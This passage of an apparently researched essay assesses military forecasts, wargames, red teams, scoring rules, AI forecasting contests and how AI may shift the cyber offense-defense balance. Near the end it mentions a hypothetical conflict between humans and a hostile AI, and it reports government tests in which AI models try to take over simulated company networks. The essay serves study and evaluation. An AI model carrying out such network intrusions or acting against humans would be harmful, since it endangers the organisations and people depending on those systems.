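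Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) tested 890 people and found a larger-than-average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) tested 431 Brazilians and found no difference in its main analysis. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two failures and one success, but the reports of the two failures describe their results in almost the same words and may cover the same study.

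A shift of around ten points can make a close decision look like a blunder, but it doesn't account for Foch's mistake, which is visible in his own arithmetic. The bias is also hard to correct by trying to be fair. A review by Roese and Vohs (2012), also titled *Hindsight Bias*, recommends thinking of other causes that could have produced the same outcome, but Guilbault and colleagues found just as much bias in studies that tried to reduce it as in other studies. Roese and Vohs also report that the bias grows with the quality of the story, so people who learn military history from well-written books may be more prone to it.

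### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

In *Hindsight bias*, an essay on his early research, Fischhoff acknowledges that his experiments owed a great deal to Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), a study of the Japanese attack of December 1941. Wohlstetter asked how the United States could have had so many warnings and still been unprepared. She concluded that the true warnings ("signals") had arrived among much more irrelevant or misleading information ("noise").

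In September 1941, for example, Tokyo told its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships were in each. American codebreakers translated the message in October. In hindsight it plainly reads like preparation for an air raid, but Tokyo was also asking about ships in Manila, Panama and West Coast ports, so an officer could take it for ordinary, if unusually thorough, spying. There was also good evidence that Japan was about to attack Southeast Asia, which it did. The navy's war warning to its commanders on November 27 named the Philippines, Thailand and Borneo as possible targets, but not Hawaii.

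Wohlstetter wrote that after the event a signal is "always crystal clear", because we know which disaster it pointed to. The CIA's review of her book also quotes her point that no single person or agency ever had all the signals at once; a historian can read them together. In *Cuba and Pearl Harbor* (1965), she said that recalling the mood of the weeks before the Cuban missile crisis was already almost as hard as recreating the weeks before Pearl Harbor.

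Noise is a better excuse for missing the date of the attack than for neglecting the possibility of one. In March 1941, two American commanders in Hawaii, Frederick Martin and Patrick Bellinger, wrote that the most likely and dangerous attack on Oahu was an air raid from carriers, possibly at dawn. Northridge's *Pearl Harbor: Estimating Then and Now* puts more emphasis on national stereotypes and wishful thinking among intelligence officers. Someone who thinks an enemy can't carry out an operation will dismiss even a clear sign of it.

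Wohlstetter's argument also applies to an Israeli sergeant's warning that Hamas was practicing for a large raid. The sergeant was right, but to judge the officers who dismissed the warning, we would need to know how many equally confident warnings they had received that proved wrong.

### Forgotten successes, heeded warnings and single outcomes

Famous forecasts are a biased sample. Suppose officials make 100 forecasts and 80 are right. If historians write about 15 of the 20 failures but only 8 of the successes, readers will learn of 23 forecasts and conclude that about two-thirds of all forecasts fail. Biddle listed six inventions whose effects on war people had overestimated: dynamite, the machine gun, the naval torpedo, the airplane, strategic bombing and the atom bomb. The list, which the Marine Corps Association repeats, is good evidence that people make this mistake, but we can't use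 it to estimate how often they do because it leaves out the inventions that people judged correctly.

Selection also exaggerates the foresight of people who turned out to be right. Historians cite Prételat's 1938 map exercise because the Germans did come through the Ardennes. If he or his colleagues ran other exercises in which the Germans broke through elsewhere, few people would mention them now.

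Some warnings look wrong because people acted on them. In 1934 Rowe expected Britain to be defeated unless scientists found a new method of air defense. They found one, so Britain's survival doesn't count against his warning. Someone who warns of a disaster without saying what could prevent it can claim to have been right if it happens and to have prevented it if it doesn't. Acting on a reassuring forecast can also make it wrong. The Admiralty's confidence in ASDIC was one reason Britain had so few escorts in 1939, and the shortage helped the U-boats.

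A single outcome also can't show that a probability was wrong, since events with a 30 percent chance should happen three times in ten. Fischhoff points out that nobody can refute an estimate of 7 percent or 98.6 percent for the chance of nuclear war in the 1960s, because the absence of a war rules out only 100 percent.

An outcome is still some evidence of whether a judgment was an error. Suppose one analyst gives an event a 30 percent chance, another gives it 80 percent, and we think they are equally likely to be right. If the event happens, we should now be about 73 percent confident in the second analyst's estimate (80 divided by 110). American intelligence gave Ukraine's 2023 offensive roughly an even chance of success, so its failure is hardly any evidence against that estimate. In most of the older cases, the generals and ministers gave no probabilities, so we can't do this calculation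 for them.

### A test that starts from what people knew

Under a fairer test, a forecast was an error, whatever happened later, if it was specific enough to be wrong and the forecaster ignored contrary evidence they could have obtained at the time. If a specific forecast rested on the best available evidence and still failed, the forecaster was unlucky. A forecast too vague to fail has a different fault, since nobody can learn anything from its outcome.

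Hindsight can also affect the answer to the second question, because historians know what to look for in the archives. The table therefore gives most weight to evidence recorded or pointed out before the outcome.

| Case and claim | Specific? | Contrary evidence at the time | Ignored? | Verdict and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1914: faster-firing rifles help the attacker (Foch) | Yes | Foch's own figures; Japanese losses in Manchuria | Partly: he admitted that the approach would be deadlier | Error (high) |
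| Bombers: 600,000 deaths in 60 days (1937) | Yes | A national average of 16 casualties per ton in the First World War; 17.2 in Barcelona, known by mid-1939 | Mostly, though some departments may not have seen the Barcelona figures | Error in size (medium for 1937, high by mid-1939) |
| ASDIC: submarines would never again cause the problem of 1917 | Mostly | Night surface attacks in 1918; doubts among the navy's own specialists | Yes, by the planners | Error (high) |
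| Maginot Line: large forts would withstand direct attack | Yes | The fall of Liège | No: engineers built much stronger forts | Sound (high) |
| Maginot Line: Germany would need a week or more to prepare a crossing of the Meuse | Yes | Prételat's exercise | Yes: Gamelin thought it too pessimistic | Error (medium) |
| Encryption: without key recovery, it would devastate the fight against crime (Freeh) | No date or measure | Only 12 frustrated FBI intercepts in 1996 | No: Freeh cited them as the start of a trend | Exaggerated, and much too early about wiretaps (medium) |
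| Cyber Pearl Harbor: hackers could destroy, kill and paralyze (Panetta) | No date or probability | Limited damage from earlier attacks | Partly | Impossible to score (high) |

The verdict on 1914 applies to Foch and officers who reasoned as he did, but not to German leaders if Lieber is right that they expected a long war. The verdict on the Meuse warrants only medium confidence because it rests largely on one exercise and because, as May argues, France's prospects looked good to most informed people.

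The bomber estimate is the hardest to judge, because the Air Staff could have chosen an even more alarming multiplier from its own records. Its clearer mistake was to apply the same multiplier throughout 60 days of bombing. Officials could have noticed this in 1937 without new data.

In all four cases, the forecaster's own organization already had the contrary evidence, so better intelligence about the enemy would not have corrected the errors. Foch had printed the evidence in his book, the Air Staff had it in its files, the Admiralty's specialists knew it, and a French general had produced it.

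### Why organizations overlook what they know

*On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin 2026), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, attributes a related habit, American optimism about new weapons, to psychological, cultural and organizational causes. Two of its main examples are missile defense and the rail gun.

In 1961 Richard Morse, the US Army's director of research and development, testified that no competent technical person he knew questioned any part of Nike Zeus, a planned system of nuclear-armed interceptors. In 1966 the secretary of the army said that engineers had solved all the major problems of its successor, Nike-X. The army opened one missile defense site near Grand Forks, North Dakota, in 1975, but shut it down within months because it cost too much and might not stop a large attack. The engineers may have been right that the interceptors would work,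 but the forecast still failed because the Soviet Union could build more warheads than the site could shoot down.

The rail gun, which uses electric current instead of explosives to fire a projectile, failed for technical reasons. Its supporters promised ranges of more than 200 nautical miles, but heat wore out the barrels quickly, and ships couldn't supply enough power for a useful rate of fire. The US Navy canceled it in 2021 after spending about $500 million over fifteen years.

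Lin lists motivated reasoning among the psychological causes, meaning that people demand less evidence for conclusions they like than for those they dislike. This seems to fit Foch, who accepted a growing surplus of bullets as proof without checking the ratio. Lin also describes the "fallacy of the last move", the belief that an opponent will have no answer to a new weapon. In the early 1970s the United States began deploying missiles that could each strike several separate targets, and American officials expected to keep this advantage for a generation. The Soviet Union soon deployed its own, which were larger and could carry more warheads.

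One cultural cause is that many Americans believe radar and the atomic bomb won the Second World War, so they expect technology to win again. Lin also cites the military's "can-do" attitude, which is useful in battle but dangerous in a technical review. When Ronald Reagan's government planned a shield against Soviet missiles in the 1980s, Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, called the goal "so eminently desirable that we can and will find solutions". The program cost tens of billions of dollars and, according to Lin, never led to a deployed weapon.

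The organizational cause is competition for money. A program manager who admits to serious problems may lose the budget to a rival, so he has a reason to sound hopeful even if he isn't. Lin concedes that outsiders can't tell such feigned optimism from the sincere kind.

Lin's evidence has the selection problem described above. The article's main examples are programs that failed or disappointed, and Lin doesn't compare them with a sample of programs that performed as promised. Some of the enthusiastic quotations also come from companies that were selling the weapon, so they are closer to advertising than to forecasts.

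Optimism also can't explain the predictions about bombers, encryption or cyberattacks, which were alarming. The organizational cause explains these better. The Air Staff wanted more bombers, the FBI wanted key escrow, and Panetta wanted a cybersecurity bill, so each had a reason to describe a terrible threat. But a forecast that serves an interest can still be right. The Air Staff competed with the Admiralty for money, and it was right to doubt that ASDIC would be enough. It seems to matter more whether someone with the opposite interest, or none, gets to examine the figures before the government acts on them. The National Research Council did this for encryption in 1996, and its advice has proved better than Freeh's warning.

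### Testing Amara's law

Lin also relies on Amara's law, named after the futurist Roy Amara, which holds that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The proposed reason is that early forecasts focus on direct uses, many of which disappoint, while indirect uses take decades to appear. Kathleen Hicks, a former deputy defense secretary, gives the example of electricity. Armies have made little use of it to electrocute enemies, but they depend on it for radios, radar and computers.

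The naval torpedo fits the law well. In the 1880s a group of French naval officers thought small torpedo boats would make battleships obsolete. Navies responded with searchlights, quick-firing guns and destroyers, and kept building battleships. Thirty years later, submarines armed with torpedoes came close to cutting off Britain's supplies. Encryption also fits fairly well, if we count Blaze's skepticism in 2011 as the underestimate.

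Other cases contradict one half of the law or the other:

- GPS is Lin's main example, but the early forecasts were too low. In 1977 government auditors objected that the system's future users had not formally established a need for it.
- European armies underestimated defensive firepower in the short run, since it stopped them within months in 1914.
- Calcara and colleagues' skepticism about drones looked much too strong within about three years of publication.
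- The precision weapons and networks of 1991 may have had less effect in the long run than their supporters expected. Military Strategy Magazine observes that after thirty years, people increasingly regard this supposed revolution as mundane. But a technology can also seem mundane because every army now uses it.

The law is hard to refute because the short run has no defined length. If a weapon disappoints for forty years, its supporters can say the long run hasn't begun. The law's second half also benefits from selection. People forget technologies that never became useful, as Lin notes, so the ones they remember after thirty years are mostly those that did better than the early skeptics expected.

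A proper test of Amara's law would start with all the technologies that armed forces promoted in a given year, collect dated predictions about each, and check them after five years and again after thirty. Lin gives examples rather than a count of this kind. Without one, a defense ministry can't use the law to decide whether a disappointing weapon should be funded for another ten years or cancelled, as the rail gun was.

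## How well wargames, red teams and forecasting tournaments have predicted

A defense ministry can check a forecast before acting on it. Officers can play out the war in a game, a red team can attack the plan as an opponent would, or forecasters can state probabilities and score them against what happens. All three methods have had successes, but only the last has produced enough scored predictions to show how often it is right.

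### The Naval War College and the war with Japan

In a wargame, people make decisions for opposing sides while umpires apply rules about what each side can see and hit. From 1919 to 1941, students at the US Naval War College spent a significant part of an 11-month course playing such games, according to the Hoover Institution. Each year's games ended with a month-long "Big Game", usually about a war with Japan, and the scenarios gave both sides plenty of aircraft.

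Under early versions of Plan Orange, the American plan for war with Japan, the battle fleet would sail straight across the Pacific to the Philippines. In a 1933 game, players found that the fleet would arrive with damaged ships and nowhere to repair them. By the mid-1930s the navy planned to capture island bases along the way instead, roughly as it did from 1943.

The navy's staff studies and exercises at sea also contributed to the change. According to another Hoover Institution essay, traditional officers often ignored or dismissed the college's games.

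Chester Nimitz, who had studied at Newport and commanded the Pacific Fleet during the war, later said that officers there had played out the war in so many ways that only the kamikazes, Japanese pilots who crashed their aircraft into ships, surprised them. He exaggerated, because Japanese torpedoes had also surprised American officers. At Savo Island in August 1942, Japanese cruisers sank four Allied heavy cruisers in one night, partly with torpedoes that had a far longer range than those officers thought possible. The Newport games had not prepared them for these torpedoes because the umpires could only write rules for weapons they knew about.

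Nimitz's praise also shows why a wargame isn't a forecast. If officers play a war in hundreds of ways, at least one game will probably resemble what happens. Playing so many games is excellent preparation, but nobody could have known in 1935 which one the war would resemble.

### The Japanese game before Midway

In early May 1942, Japanese officers wargamed their plan to capture Midway Atoll and destroy the American carriers when they came to defend it. In the battle a month later, Japan lost four carriers. *H-006-1*, an overview by the US Navy's Naval History and Heritage Command, gives a popular version of the game in which the officer playing the Americans did exactly what Nimitz later did, the umpire ruled this "impossible", and the Japanese side got its lost ships back.

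The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021) describes a different incident, in which the American player attacked the Japanese carriers with bombers based on Midway. The umpire rolled two dice to decide how many bombs hit and got nine, enough to sink the *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Matome Ugaki, the Japanese fleet's chief of staff, thought this was ludicrous. In the usual account, he cut the nine hits to three, which saved the *Akagi*, and the *Kaga* returned for the next stage of the game.

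That account comes largely from a postwar book by the Japanese naval aviator Mitsuo Fuchida and a colleague. According to HistoryNet, Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully refuted much of what Fuchida wrote about the battle in their 2005 history *Shattered Sword*. But they too criticized the game, calling it "four days of scripted silliness".

Ugaki's ruling on the bombers was more reasonable than it sounds, because in the real battle aircraft from Midway attacked the Japanese carriers repeatedly without hitting any of them. Dive bombers from American carriers did the damage. The umpire's dice therefore produced nearly the right result, but with the wrong aircraft causing the damage.

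Because of the game, the planners told Chuichi Nagumo, who commanded the carriers, to keep half his attack aircraft armed for use against ships. On the morning of the battle, he was rearming those aircraft for a second strike on the island when a scout plane reported the American fleet.

Because the umpire rolled dice, a single game is also weak evidence of how likely an outcome was. If the total on the dice was the number of hits, he would have rolled nine or more only 28 percent of the time, so a second game with identical moves would probably have ended differently. Playing more games would help only a little. If the Japanese had lost their carriers in three games out of ten, the true chance of losing them under those rules could plausibly have been anywhere from 7 to 65 percent. The rules could also be wrong, and if they made land-based bombers too accurate, playing more games would not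 correct the error.

Games are more reliable for finding options that players can then check, as Gilbert Roberts did in Liverpool when he compared possible U-boat attacks with reports from sea. The Japanese navy had gradually moved away from this kind of checking. CIMSEC's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow* describes the navy's games between the wars as increasingly deterministic, with officers using insights from them as evidence.

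### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002 the US Joint Forces Command held Millennium Challenge, a $250 million exercise in which 13,500 participants simulated a war set in 2007. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell led the blue team, which played the American forces. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the 90-person red team, which played a country that most participants took for Iraq or Iran.

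*Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) draws on interviews with most of the senior officials involved. The blue team opened with an ultimatum whose demands included surrender. Van Riper, who led the red team, expected an invasion to follow, so he struck first with missiles launched from land, merchant ships and low-flying aircraft, and with speedboats full of explosives. He sank 19 ships, including an aircraft carrier, in five or ten minutes.

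General Buck Kernan, the head of the command, had the controllers refloat the fleet. The restart was defensible, because real paratroopers and marines were waiting to practice an assault and had only a 36-hour window to do it. The controllers' later orders are harder to justify. They forbade Van Riper to shoot at transport aircraft, told him to put his air defenses where the blue team could easily destroy them, and refused to let him use chemical weapons. He gave up command of the red team after six days. The command later admitted in its report that the controllers had scripted the ending so that the blue team would win.

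In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), Van Riper wrote that the controllers counted only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship, because they had worked out the minimum the blue team needed to continue. A flaw in the simulation had prevented blue ships from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft, but removing all of those hits lowered a retired naval officer's estimate of the losses by only one ship. Other errors helped the blue team, which by Van Riper's count fired 67 more missile interceptors than the navy could have had by 2007.

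The Pentagon released part of the report in 2024, eleven years after the researcher Nate Jones asked for it. According to the National Security Archive (2024), Jones thinks Van Riper's findings foreshadowed the challenges of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That is too generous if it includes the sinking of American warships, the exercise's most famous episode, because Iraq sank none in 2003. Van Riper had shown that a surprise attack by missiles and small boats deserved serious study, but not how likely it was to work. The controllers lost the chance to learn more when they stopped him from trying anything else unexpected.

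### Who can overrule a red team

A red team is useful only if the people whose plan it attacks can't restrict the attack and bad results reach someone willing to act on them. Joint Forces Command failed on both counts, and it had done so before. In a 2001 exercise called Unified Vision, controllers told Van Riper that the blue team had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although the blue commander never knew where they were. The controllers had assumed that future sensors would find them. The command then told Congress that the exercise had supported its ideas about future warfare. When Van Riper complained, officials promised him that the next year's exercise would be an honest contest.

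After Millennium Challenge, Van Riper gave copies of his report to the command's senior leaders but, according to Zenko, never heard back. The public learned of his complaints only because someone leaked an email to the *Army Times*.

Eligible Receiver, the 1997 exercise that led to the Pentagon's task force for network defense, is a better example because its red team didn't belong to the commands it was attacking. Even Millennium Challenge had some effect on Bell, the officer who lost the fleet. He called it a "eureka" moment and estimated that he later set up at least 20 red teams in Europe and Korea. This is good evidence that he changed his mind, but it doesn't show what those teams found.

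An independent red team can still be biased. Van Riper already thought the command's ideas were dangerous and wanted to prove it. That probably made him a better opponent but a worse judge of how likely his attack was to succeed. A red team that tries twenty attacks and succeeds with one has found a weakness, but a real enemy may not know about it or want to exploit it. Organizations keep most red-team findings secret, so outsiders can't count how many of the warnings proved right.

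### Scoring experts

The Brier score measures the accuracy of forecasts stated as probabilities. For each forecast, we take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and square it. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better.

Suppose three analysts each forecast ten offensives, of which eight succeed.

| Forecast for every offensive | Score for each success | Score for each failure | Brier score |
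|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 100 percent | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 50 percent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The analyst who said 80 percent does best because her forecasts are calibrated, meaning they match how often the offensives succeeded. But she couldn't tell which two would fail. A forecaster who gave each of the eight successful offensives a 95 percent chance of success and each of the two failures a 20 percent chance would score 0.01.

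In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking experts for political and economic forecasts that he could check. He collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people and published the results in 2005. On average the experts did little better than chance, and simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, beat them. Events they had called impossible happened about 15 percent of the time. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything by one big theory, which is a reason to be wary of anyone who thinks technology always favors the attacker.

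Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. In 2011 a research agency serving American intelligence began a four-year forecasting tournament, which Tetlock and Barbara Mellers won with a team of volunteers called the Good Judgment Project. They grouped the most accurate 2 percent or so, whom they called superforecasters, into teams. Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports. But most of the tournament's questions resolved within a year, whereas the Admiralty's assurance about submarines had to hold for years.

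### Forecasts of military technology for 2020

Kott and Perconti (2018) scored much longer-range forecasts in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 predictions for about 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world. A prediction counted as true if someone had built and tested a complete system, offered one for sale or used one, even experimentally. The scientists could also give partial credit.

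The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Predictions about sensors, computing, communications and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Robert Albright had found a similar difference in predictions made in 1967 for the year 2000. He suggested that computers and communications were easier to predict because they had been steadily improving and getting cheaper.

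The 0.76 may overstate the forecasts' accuracy. Kott and Perconti dropped statements that were too vague to judge and left out undated predictions, including Krepinevich's. They also didn't count technologies that nobody had predicted, which they acknowledge is a profound limitation. Some of the predictions were easy. One was that a drone would carry a laser to guide weapons to a target, which the US Army had already tried in the 1980s. But Kott and Perconti also changed "might be available" to "will be available", which probably lowered the scores of cautious forecasters.

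Measured accuracy also depends heavily on the scoring rule. An earlier study by Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as right only if the technology arrived close to the predicted date. For a technology predicted to arrive in 20 years, that meant 14 to 26 years after the forecast. Only 14 percent of the long-range forecasts in the study passed.

Kott and Perconti assessed only forecasts of whether a device would work. Three of their five sources predicted that swarms of armed drones could destroy many ground targets. A general who believed this in 2000 would not have known whether drones would help Russia advance in Ukraine or help Ukraine stop the advance.

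### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, asked a panel of experts what the best AI system would score on a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*. The test had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points, but the score still came about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

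Superforecasters haven't clearly done better than experts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on long-term risks with 169 participants. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups underestimated AI's progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

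Some forecasts have been fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was about right on two tests and fairly close on two more. It was 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill and the most relevant of the five to attack and defense. Epoch attributes this partly to forecasters assuming the test was hard instead of extending the trend in earlier scores.

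According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, some experts think these errors amount to one big mistake because progress on different tests tends to rise and fall together. That is a good reason not to count each test as separate evidence. But forecasters made the same mistake year after year, even after seeing the earlier results, so it probably wasn't just bad luck.

### AI systems as forecasters

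AI systems have meanwhile become good forecasters. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests between AI programs and a team of ten professional forecasters, whose answers it hides from the programs. The table shows the average score per question of a team of the best programs, as reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Zero would be a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

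| Contest | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The differences in 2026 are too small to show that the professionals were better. In September 2026 an AI program also became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to anyone. But the contest's questions covered only about four months, and the entrants weren't necessarily the best human forecasters.

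In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, mostly working alone and updating little. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute itself had warned that the comparison with 2024 grows less reliable over time.

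Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and the test shows forecasters the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026) checked whether anyone had improved on that price. Of the forecasters with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none, including the superforecasters, reliably beat it. A forecaster who mostly copies the market can do well on this test but would be little help in predicting a secret weapon or a war ten years away, because there is usually no market for such questions.

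Predictions about attack and defense are also conditional. An analyst wants to know what will happen if both sides acquire a weapon, and whether the weapon would be the cause. AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten. The institute is now testing them with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. A single wargame can't provide probabilities, but researchers can reload a saved Freeciv game, change one thing and play it again many times. This lets them estimate how likely each outcome is in Freeciv, though not in a real war.

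### Dividing up the forecast

Each method can help with a different part of a prediction about attack and defense. For example, years before 2014, when the US Army was buying the Excalibur shell, technology forecasters could have estimated whether such a shell would work, and Kott and Perconti's results suggest they would have had a good chance of being right. A red team with jammers could have tested whether an enemy could make it miss. In a wargame, officers playing the enemy could have looked for ways to avoid the shell, while those on the other side saw how much their plans depended on it. Forecasters could then have put a probability on a narrow question, such as whether the hit rate would fall below 30 percent within a year of the shell's first use against a major army.

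The last step, from battlefield success to a political result, is the hardest to forecast. A wargame can suggest how a government might respond, but Tetlock's experts did little better than chance on political questions, and the superforecasters did best on events less than a year away.

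## Forecasts of how AI shifts attack and defense, 2019 to 2026

A forecast of how AI will affect attack and defense is also a forecast of how much power the best AI models will give whoever has them. Suppose one country's models are a year ahead of everyone else's. If models that anyone can download are good enough to break into power companies and hospitals, rivals can still threaten the leading country, so its lead gives it less power. If only the newest models can find and fix flaws fast enough to stop such attacks, other countries have to rely on the leader for protection, which gives it more power.

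*Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls for advanced AI, compares countries that fall behind to organizations with old computer systems and small budgets. Such organizations face attackers with better tools but can't use AI defenses.

### Growth on both sides

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, hypothesized that when attackers and defenders both become more capable, the growth first helps attackers and later helps defenders. They called this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They argued that the ratio of attack spending to defense spending needed for a successful attack can change with the amount each side spends. A common definition of the balance implies that this ratio is fixed, so if an attacker needs $3 million to beat $1 million of defense, $6 million should be just enough to beat $2 million.

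One of their two main examples is the search for software flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side finds a share *p* of them, independently of the other. The attacker finds 100*p* flaws, and the defender misses a share 1 − *p* of those, so 100*p*(1 − *p*) flaws are open to attack. If each side finds 10 percent of the flaws, 9 are open to attack. The number rises to 25 if each finds half, then falls back to 9 if each finds 90 percent.

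When attackers and defenders each find only a few of a program's flaws, they rarely find the same ones. If a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds 10 percent of them, the defender finds and fixes, on average, only one of the attacker's ten. The computer scientist Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that searching for flaws does defenders little good because this overlap is so small. If each side finds 90 percent, the defender fixes an average of 81 of the attacker's 90.

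Garfinkel and Dafoe assumed that each side finds flaws independently of the other, that nobody adds new flaws to the program, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort until no flaws are left. They also treated a flaw as useless to the attacker once the defender had found it. But somebody still has to write a fix, and every user has to install it. If 30 percent of the flaws the defender finds stay unpatched, the formula becomes 100*p*(1 − 0.7*p*). The table shows how many of the 100 flaws are then open to attack.

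| Share of flaws each side finds | All finds patched | 30% unpatched | 50% unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0 | 9.3 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25.0 | 32.5 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9.0 | 33.3 | 49.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 30.0 | 50.0 |

If 30 percent of flaws stay unpatched, the number peaks at about 36 and falls only to 30 when both sides find every flaw. If half or more stay unpatched, the number never falls, however good the tools become. The defensive half of the hypothesis therefore depends on patching as much as on discovery.

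The assumption that attackers and defenders discover flaws independently may understate defenders' chances. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, leaving attackers with fewer that defenders have missed. For this reason, Garfinkel and Dafoe called the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. They thought defenders would clearly gain in the long run if they could find a large majority of flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones.

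The 2019 model leaves out speed, which also matters. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats flaws as a queue that grows as people discover them and shrinks as defenders patch them. In its example, the queue grows substantially if AI speeds up only the attackers. In an example from *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), AI speeds up both sides, and the expected number of attacks still goes from finite to unlimited. Defenders patch flaws fast enough, but they don't discover them fast enough to keep up with the growing number of attackers. The numbers in both examples are illustrative, so they can't be used to predict which side AI will help, but the second example shows that the balance can shift even when AI speeds up both sides equally.

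*Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) warns that forecasts of changes in the balance have often failed. It argues that the effects of having more of an existing capability are easier to analyze than those of a new kind of force, because armies and hackers have to learn new tactics by trial and error. Its hypothesis covers AI that finds the same flaws faster, but not AI that invents a new kind of attack.

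### Whether the balance changes much at all

In late 2023 Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics blogger, argued that the offense-defense balance rarely changes much, even during technological revolutions. The cost of computing had fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, yet hackers had neither disappeared nor taken over the internet. The cost of sequencing a human genome had fallen about a million-fold without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. The share of the world's population killed in war each year varied widely between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend. Tabarrok tentatively suggested that the balance is stable because every attacker also has to defend. Invaders have to hold the territory they take, and hackers need good security of their own.

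Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied that war deaths don't measure the balance. Strong defenses can make a war longer and deadlier, as they did on the Western Front. A stable average also doesn't help a society that loses everything during a temporary imbalance. O'Keefe was thinking mainly of a conflict between humans and a hostile AI, which doesn't breathe and so might not need to protect itself from the weapons it used. He also argued that the worst wars were getting deadlier, but he moved away from that claim after another writer questioned the statistics.

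O'Keefe is right about the measure. Losses from hacking can look stable because people put valuable things online only when they can protect them, and spend more on protection as the danger grows. By Tabarrok's own figures, the US military's cybersecurity budget grew faster than the economy for forty years. Tabarrok's evidence is still a good reason to distrust any forecast in which attackers get better tools and defenders don't adapt.

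### What research institutes expected

Research institutes have mostly given conditional answers. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists forty-four ways AI might affect cyber conflict and concludes that no single answer covers them all. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argued in May 2025 that defenders could gain more than attackers, because they control their own networks and can delay intruders, and because AI could do work that now overwhelms them. CSET called this advantage "far from guaranteed", because it requires AI to be reliable and defenders to keep up with new attacks.

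In September 2025, CNAS (2025) judged that AI had so far helped defenders on balance, by letting them do more defensive work and respond to attacks in real time. It warned that this might not last, partly because the best models were becoming more expensive to run, which could favor rich attackers who spend heavily on a few valuable targets.

The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) predicts that attackers will gain in the near term. AI can easily reduce the steps and time needed for attackers' work, such as finding flaws and deceiving employees. Defenders have to check alerts, coordinate teams and repair systems in use, which is harder to speed up. In the longer term, the National Academies think defenders could gain a lasting advantage because they can see all of their own networks and attackers can't.

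This forecast resembles offensive-then-defensive scaling, but it has defenders gaining when their organizations have adapted, rather than when they have found most of the flaws, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's account. It doesn't contradict CNAS, which was describing the years up to 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* left the question open, and said the answer depended partly on choices about research funding, standards and access to models.

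### AI attacks on simulated networks

Much of the best evidence about what AI can do comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In some of its tests, a model tries to take over a simulated company network, known as a cyber range. The table combines results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published in December (AISI, 2026).

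| Range | Defenses | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weak | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Weak | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | No active defense | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
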